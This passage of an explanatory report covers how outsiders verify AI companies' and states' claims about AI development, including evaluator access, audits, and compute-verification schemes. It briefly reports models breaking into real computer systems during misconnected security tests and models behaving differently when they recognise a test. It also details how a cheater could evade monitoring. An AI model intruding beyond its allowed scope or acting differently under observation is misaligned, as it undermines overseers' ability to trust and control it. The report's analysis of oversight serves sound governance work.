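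The access also revealed that one public statement was defensible but incomplete. In its public risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

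A committee of the British House of Commons then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to give the committee the full report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee therefore has to trust METR, much as someone relying on a hardware attestation has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

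### Which false claims would come to light

Outside evaluators are most useful when a company is honest but mistaken. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and noticed that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

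Even preparing for an evaluator can reveal mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests that were wrongly connected to the internet. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

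A covert company, which lies only if it expects to get away with it, faces a greater risk of exposure from evaluators who choose what to examine than from those who see only what the company selects. Suppose ten of a company's 300 researchers know that it invented a test result. Evaluators who interview 15 of the 300 at random have about a 41% chance of meeting at least one of the ten. If each of the ten would admit the lie only half the time, the chance of hearing about it falls to about 22%. If the company picks the 15, it can reduce the chance to zero. Access to internal messages would help because employees wrote most of them without expecting an evaluator to read them.

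Random samples of transcripts can catch misbehaviour that the company has overlooked. If a model misbehaves in one in 10,000 transcripts, METR would need to examine about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing an example, which it would still have to recognise. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which can distort the evidence even when everyone at the company is honest.

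None of this would reliably stop a malicious company. It could delete records before the evaluators arrived, train a model on machines they did not know about, or show them an edited database. A METR employee who reads Anthropic's logs on an Anthropic laptop sees records that Anthropic controls, which get only grade 1 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. The evaluators can compare logs, messages and interviews, so a company that forged records would have to make all of these consistent and keep many employees silent. That makes fraud harder, but nobody has measured by how much.

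Cryptographic commitments could close part of this gap with little effort. If a company gave its evaluators a hash of each day's transcripts, the evaluators could choose their samples from a set that the company couldn't change unnoticed. To detect transcripts left out of the hash, they would also need to compare the records with independent evidence, such as how much computing power the company used.

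### Why both sides accept the limits

Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It said that its redactions in METR's study removed information that could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable concern in a study of how to do AI research faster. But an outsider would need the redacted evidence to check METR's conclusion, and Anthropic decides what is sensitive even though it benefits from a favourable conclusion.

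The evaluators accept restrictions because they would otherwise see even less. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on whether the company's monitoring covers every use of a model, and testing the model cannot show that. Transluce regards its six weeks as a first step and plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

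Money and personal ties can also influence a verdict. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study, only free use of the company's models, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture, although the company acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Gyges objects that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to check it, citing METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are some evidence against capture, but they do not answer Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, which a bank cannot do to its supervisor.

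### What a legal duty adds

An Illinois law, SB 315, will take away part of that choice. Signed in July 2026, it requires large developers of frontier models to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, even if they disliked the previous year's findings. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

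An auditor who sees only records that the company selected can miss the same lies as an invited evaluator, even when the audit is mandatory. The value of a mandatory audit therefore depends largely on what the auditor may demand and on what happens to a company that deceives it. If an auditor has a 22% chance of discovering a lie, as in the example of the 15 random interviews, the penalty must be about three and a half times the gain to make lying unprofitable on average. Losing the audit certificate might be a large enough penalty, but a small fixed fine would not be.

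## States checking each other's AI development

A law like the one in Illinois works only within a country. If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, neither could send auditors into the other's companies without permission, or fine those companies for lying to the auditors. Each government would be both a prover and the other's verifier. As a prover, it would have its own intelligence services, control the data centres, and refuse to show its rival the models and data inside.

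Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a state's chip designers, chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers might all help it cheat. Most computer security relies on trusting at least one of them. For example, a chip's signature proves little if the manufacturer may be working for the state being checked, even if nobody uses the cheap physical attacks on protected hardware.

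Two things help the verifier. A state that has signed an agreement usually wants to appear to keep it, so it behaves like a covert prover. The agreements under discussion also mostly concern projects that are hard to hide because they use thousands of AI chips for months.

### From training logs to a whole regime

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) was an early plan for states to check each other's AI development. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), software built into each AI chip would regularly save a copy of the model's weights and record its hash. Inspectors would collect the logs from a sample of chips. They would then use a neutral group of computers that both sides trusted to compare the logs with the developer's training transcript.

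A transcript cannot show where a state's other chips are, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) starts with locating the chips. It then covers how to verify that known chips are not doing a large training run and that a safety test used the right model. Scher and Thiergart found that most of the methods needed years of research, but physical access could often make up for missing technology.

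Baker and colleagues combined these ideas into four claims that a verifier has to check:

- The state's reports of what its chips did are accurate.
- The reported models, data and code obey the rules.
- The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
- The state has no large collection of AI chips hidden elsewhere.

A cheater needs to get away with breaking only one of the four. If inspectors would detect a violation of any of the first three 95% of the time and a violation of the fourth 20% of the time, a sensible cheater will break the fourth by hiding chips, and the regime will have a 20% chance of catching it.

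### Six layers, each with a way to fail

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each could in principle check all four claims, so that one layer can catch what another misses.

| Layer | How it would work | How it could fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | AI chips sign records of their own work | The chip has a flaw or a hidden back door |
| Off-chip network tap | A separate device records data passing between chips | The tap misses the fastest links, or the data are encrypted |
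| Off-chip analog sensors | Meters measure power use, and inspectors compare it with the reported work | Secret work fits within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees can report violations safely | Only a few loyal people know |
| Interviews of personnel | Inspectors question employees | The employees lie convincingly |
| National intelligence activities | Each state spies on the other | Counterintelligence works, or other countries do not believe the spies |

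The first layer would give the most precise evidence, but engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in a chip's circuits after manufacture. Replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Network taps avoid this problem because engineers can add them to existing machines, but the fastest links carry terabytes per second through proprietary parts that manufacturers would have to redesign. The links between servers are easier to tap but reveal less, and nobody yet knows how to confirm from the traffic that a data centre ran only the reported program.

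The last three layers need little new technology, and they become more effective as more people are involved. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, 85 of them in core roles. If each of 85 people independently had a 2% chance of revealing a violation, the chance that at least one did so would be 82%, compared with 18% for ten people. To protect whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees regularly visit an office that the verifier controls, so that a visit raises no suspicion.

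Baker and colleagues describe the layers as largely independent. Three independent layers that each catch half of all violations would together catch 87.5%. But a small, loyal team could defeat whistleblower programs, interviews and human spies at once, so combining these three helps less than that figure suggests. The problem will grow if AI systems take over more of the work and fewer people need to know about it.

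### One check from start to finish

Suppose State A has promised not to train models above a certain size, and State B wants to check one of its data centres. A typical check would go like this:

1. A declares that the data centre has 10,000 AI chips. B's inspectors count them and install seals and cameras that would show whether any chips leave.
2. For a month, A logs every large job, including the program, the data, the checkpoints and the chip-hours used. It keeps the log but gives B a commitment to it.
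3. B checks the total. Ten thousand chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours, and the log has to account for nearly all of them.
4. B picks segments of the logged jobs at random.
5. A brings the records of those segments to a small group of computers that both sides trust, which repeat the work and test whether it obeyed the rules.
6. A very short result leaves the building, such as "pass" or "fail" for each segment.

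In step 5, B supplies and guards the computers, so A cannot alter the test. A controls the building around them and blocks radio signals, searches people on their way out and limits the length of the result, so B cannot steal the model. If 1% of the segments are false, B needs about 300 reruns under the 3/f rule for spot checks.

B may have to use the same type of chip as A to reproduce its results. If A's industry makes that chip, the chip could contain a hidden circuit that helps false records pass. A could convert its programs to run on B's chips, but the results would match less exactly. B could also simulate A's chips on machines it trusts, but an expert Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that this would cost about 10,000 times as much as running the real chip.

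### Where a cheater would act

A state could leave some chips out of its declaration. Nvidia was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. If 1% went missing, that would be 15,000 to 20,000 chips, about as many as the 16,384 Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, according to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because many small sites can now train a model together. Fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023, so inspectors could track new chips from the start. Chips sold before an agreement between states are harder to find.

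Chips could also report their location. A server sends a chip a random challenge and times the signed reply. If the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. But a state that extracted a chip's signing key could have another device answer from a different location, and a chip that never answers would have to be found some other way.

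A could instead hide work inside declared jobs. If it runs an experiment once and reports it as ten runs, nine tenths of the reported chip-hours are free for something else. Every rerun will succeed because the result is genuine. B can look for near-duplicates in the log and limit how many it accepts. A could also submit a program containing calculations that do not affect the result, then skip them. Baker and colleagues consider this type of padding the hardest to detect and suggest having software search the code for unused steps.

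The third way for A to hide computing work is to exploit the margin of error in B's estimates. AI chips never reach their theoretical top speed, and how close they come depends on the job and the engineers' skill. Suppose A's engineers reach 50%, a common figure in training, but B assumes 40% to avoid accusing less skilled operators. A can then finish a month's reported work in 80% of the month. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, the spare time is equivalent to 2,000 chips running all month; with 100,000 chips, it is equivalent to 20,000. If B instead assumes 50% and an honest state reaches only 40%, a fifth of that state's chip-hours will look unexplained.

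Power measurements can narrow this margin because different jobs use power in different patterns, but a cheater might be able to imitate a permitted job's pattern. Unless both sides can reproduce results exactly, reruns must also allow for small differences, which a forger can exploit, as in proof-of-learning.

### Low-trust checks and false alarms

Rival states may never agree on a computer that both trust, but each could bring its own. If state B were checking state A, taps on the cables leaving a group of A's AI chips would hash all the traffic and send B only the hashes, while A stored the traffic itself. B would later pick some of the hashes, and A would have to feed the matching traffic into a sealed room, where A's and B's machines would both repeat the work. The result would count only if the two machines agreed. The states would share only simple optical parts that both can inspect,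 such as splitters that copy a light signal.

State A could still train a secret model behind the taps, but it could not send out the weights or the model's answers without creating traffic that its declared jobs would not explain. Engineers could build much of this from existing network equipment, and designers hope to install such systems within months of an agreement.

In 2026, the debate about these designs turned to false alarms. Supporters argue that random checks are enough, because a covert prover has to escape every one of them and being caught even once would be a disaster for it. Critics reply that this is true only if an alarm means cheating, and alarms can also come from hardware failures, software bugs, or stray particles that flip bits in memory. If inspectors see many false alarms, they may learn to ignore alarms, and a cheater can then go unnoticed.

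Suppose B repeats 1,000 segments a month and 1% of honest segments raise an alarm. B expects about 10 alarms a month, and anything from 4 to 16 would be unremarkable. If A falsifies 0.3% of the segments, that adds about three alarms a month. After a year, B would have seen about 156 alarms instead of 120, which is very unlikely to be chance. But B can draw that conclusion only if it knows the honest alarm rate, and A could have inflated B's estimate of that rate by running badly maintained machines while the two sides were testing the system.

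Counting alarms is therefore a poor substitute for finding out what caused each one. The two states would have to agree beforehand on how to investigate. Baker and colleagues list steps of increasing severity, including a request for an explanation, closer inspection, a temporary shutdown of the machines and partial penalties. At each step A has to reveal more, and B has to risk a diplomatic crisis even though a broken chip may have caused the alarm.

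Exact reruns would remove most false alarms. They already look practical for running finished models, and some developers use software that gives identical results every time. Training is harder to repeat exactly because one inconsistent component changes everything that follows. Critics worry that the necessary restrictions would slow all work on monitored machines and tempt developers to move elsewhere. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that exact repeatability lengthened training by 1.6–8.2% in a test with a seven-billion-weight model on eight H100s. That is encouraging, but frontier training uses thousands of chips, and some ways of dividing the work are much harder to make repeatable.

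### Timing a chip from outside

B could also test A's chips without trusting any part of them. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, sent puzzles to graphics cards (GPUs) and timed the answers. A chip that is busy with something else answers late. Three of the puzzles measure how busy different parts of the chip are, but they have to run continuously, which takes extra power and slows legitimate work.

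The fourth tests the chip's memory. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data. At an unpredictable moment, it sends a new random number and asks for a hash that depends on both the number and the stored data. If the operator has moved the data to the computer's ordinary memory to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection. In the tests, this made responses over 350 milliseconds slower, and their times did not overlap with the normal ones. A 72-billion-weight language model running on the same chip pushed some of the data out and visibly delayed the answers, while smaller models had less effect.

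The method would suit an agreement to leave chips idle. An operator could answer the probes from another GPU of the same model, but the data fill most of a chip's memory, so the operator would need about one spare chip for every chip it wanted to free. The method is less useful if an agreement allows some kinds of work and not others, because it shows only that the memory is occupied. It also takes that memory away from honest users. Monfared and colleagues present the probes as clues rather than proof, and did not measure how often the probes would raise false alarms or miss violations.

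### Zero-knowledge records of frontier training

Zero-knowledge proofs would let a state show that it trained a model as declared without bringing the model to a shared building. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued that a different design could reduce the extra cost during training to 2–10%.

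The developer would first commit to its data, starting weights and model design. During training, the chips would hash some of the intermediate results in every layer at every step, and taps would independently hash the traffic between machines. An auditor could then challenge any step. The developer would repeat that step on its own chips and prove in zero knowledge that a random sample of the calculations was correct and matched the earlier hashes. Without the taps, a developer could make up a consistent set of hashes for training that never happened.

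Like FlashProve-Next's proofs of single replies, these proofs cover only selected steps and check the arithmetic the chips actually did. For a $100 million training run, the estimated cost to the developer is $2–10 million, mostly for making the training exactly repeatable. This estimate excludes the cost of producing the proofs.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, which would be mid-2029. They list 13 unsolved problems, and the performance figures for the complete system are targets that nobody has measured. The first version would cover only the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It would leave out reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and models that use only some of their weights at a time, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Even a finished system would not cover chips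 the state had not declared.

### Existing machines or new chips

The main disagreement is whether states can verify an agreement using the chips they already have. Ansari rated 20 hardware methods in April 2026 and found that the ones most useful for a treaty were the least developed. Inspections, power monitoring and cloud companies' records are available now. Software can also recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. It was 95% accurate in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the work. Counters built into chips, proofs of training and remote off-switches all need more research.

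| Approach | New AI chips? | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count and watch chips (Scher and Thiergart) | No | Can start immediately | Access to data centres |
| Secure processor added beside each chip (Scher and Thiergart) | No | Under two years to design and test, then installation | No estimate |
| Zero-knowledge training records (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | No | About three years to a proof of concept | 2–10% of training, plus the proofs |
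| Counters built into chips (Ansari) | Yes | 18 months to four years of development, then four years to spread | Under 1% of the chip's area in one design |
| Custom chips for verification (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Yes | Six to ten years | No estimate |

The estimates are not directly comparable, because the three years for zero-knowledge records covers only a proof of concept, while the six to ten years for custom chips includes installing them across data centres. The estimate for added processors may be optimistic, since Ansari quotes their designers as saying that strong physical security "could take several years".

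Existing chips could support some agreements sooner if states restricted what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing them into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still answer users' questions, because text is small enough to send over a slow connection. Training across groups would be slow. At ten megabytes per second, sending one full update for a model with 100 billion two-byte weights would take more than five hours. Inspectors would need to check only the cables, without seeing any code. But developers are learning to train with less communication, and Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to ten billion weights over ordinary internet connections.

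Existing hardware therefore looks adequate for coarse rules, such as a ban on very large training runs, if states accept intrusive inspections and wide margins of error. Rules about what a particular model learned, or about every use of it, need precision that only new chips or mature proofs could provide. The margins of error will also become more dangerous over time. Suppose a state can hide a fifth of the computing power needed to train the largest permitted model. If better methods each year halve the computing power needed for the same abilities, then in a little over two years that fifth will be enough to train an equally capable model.
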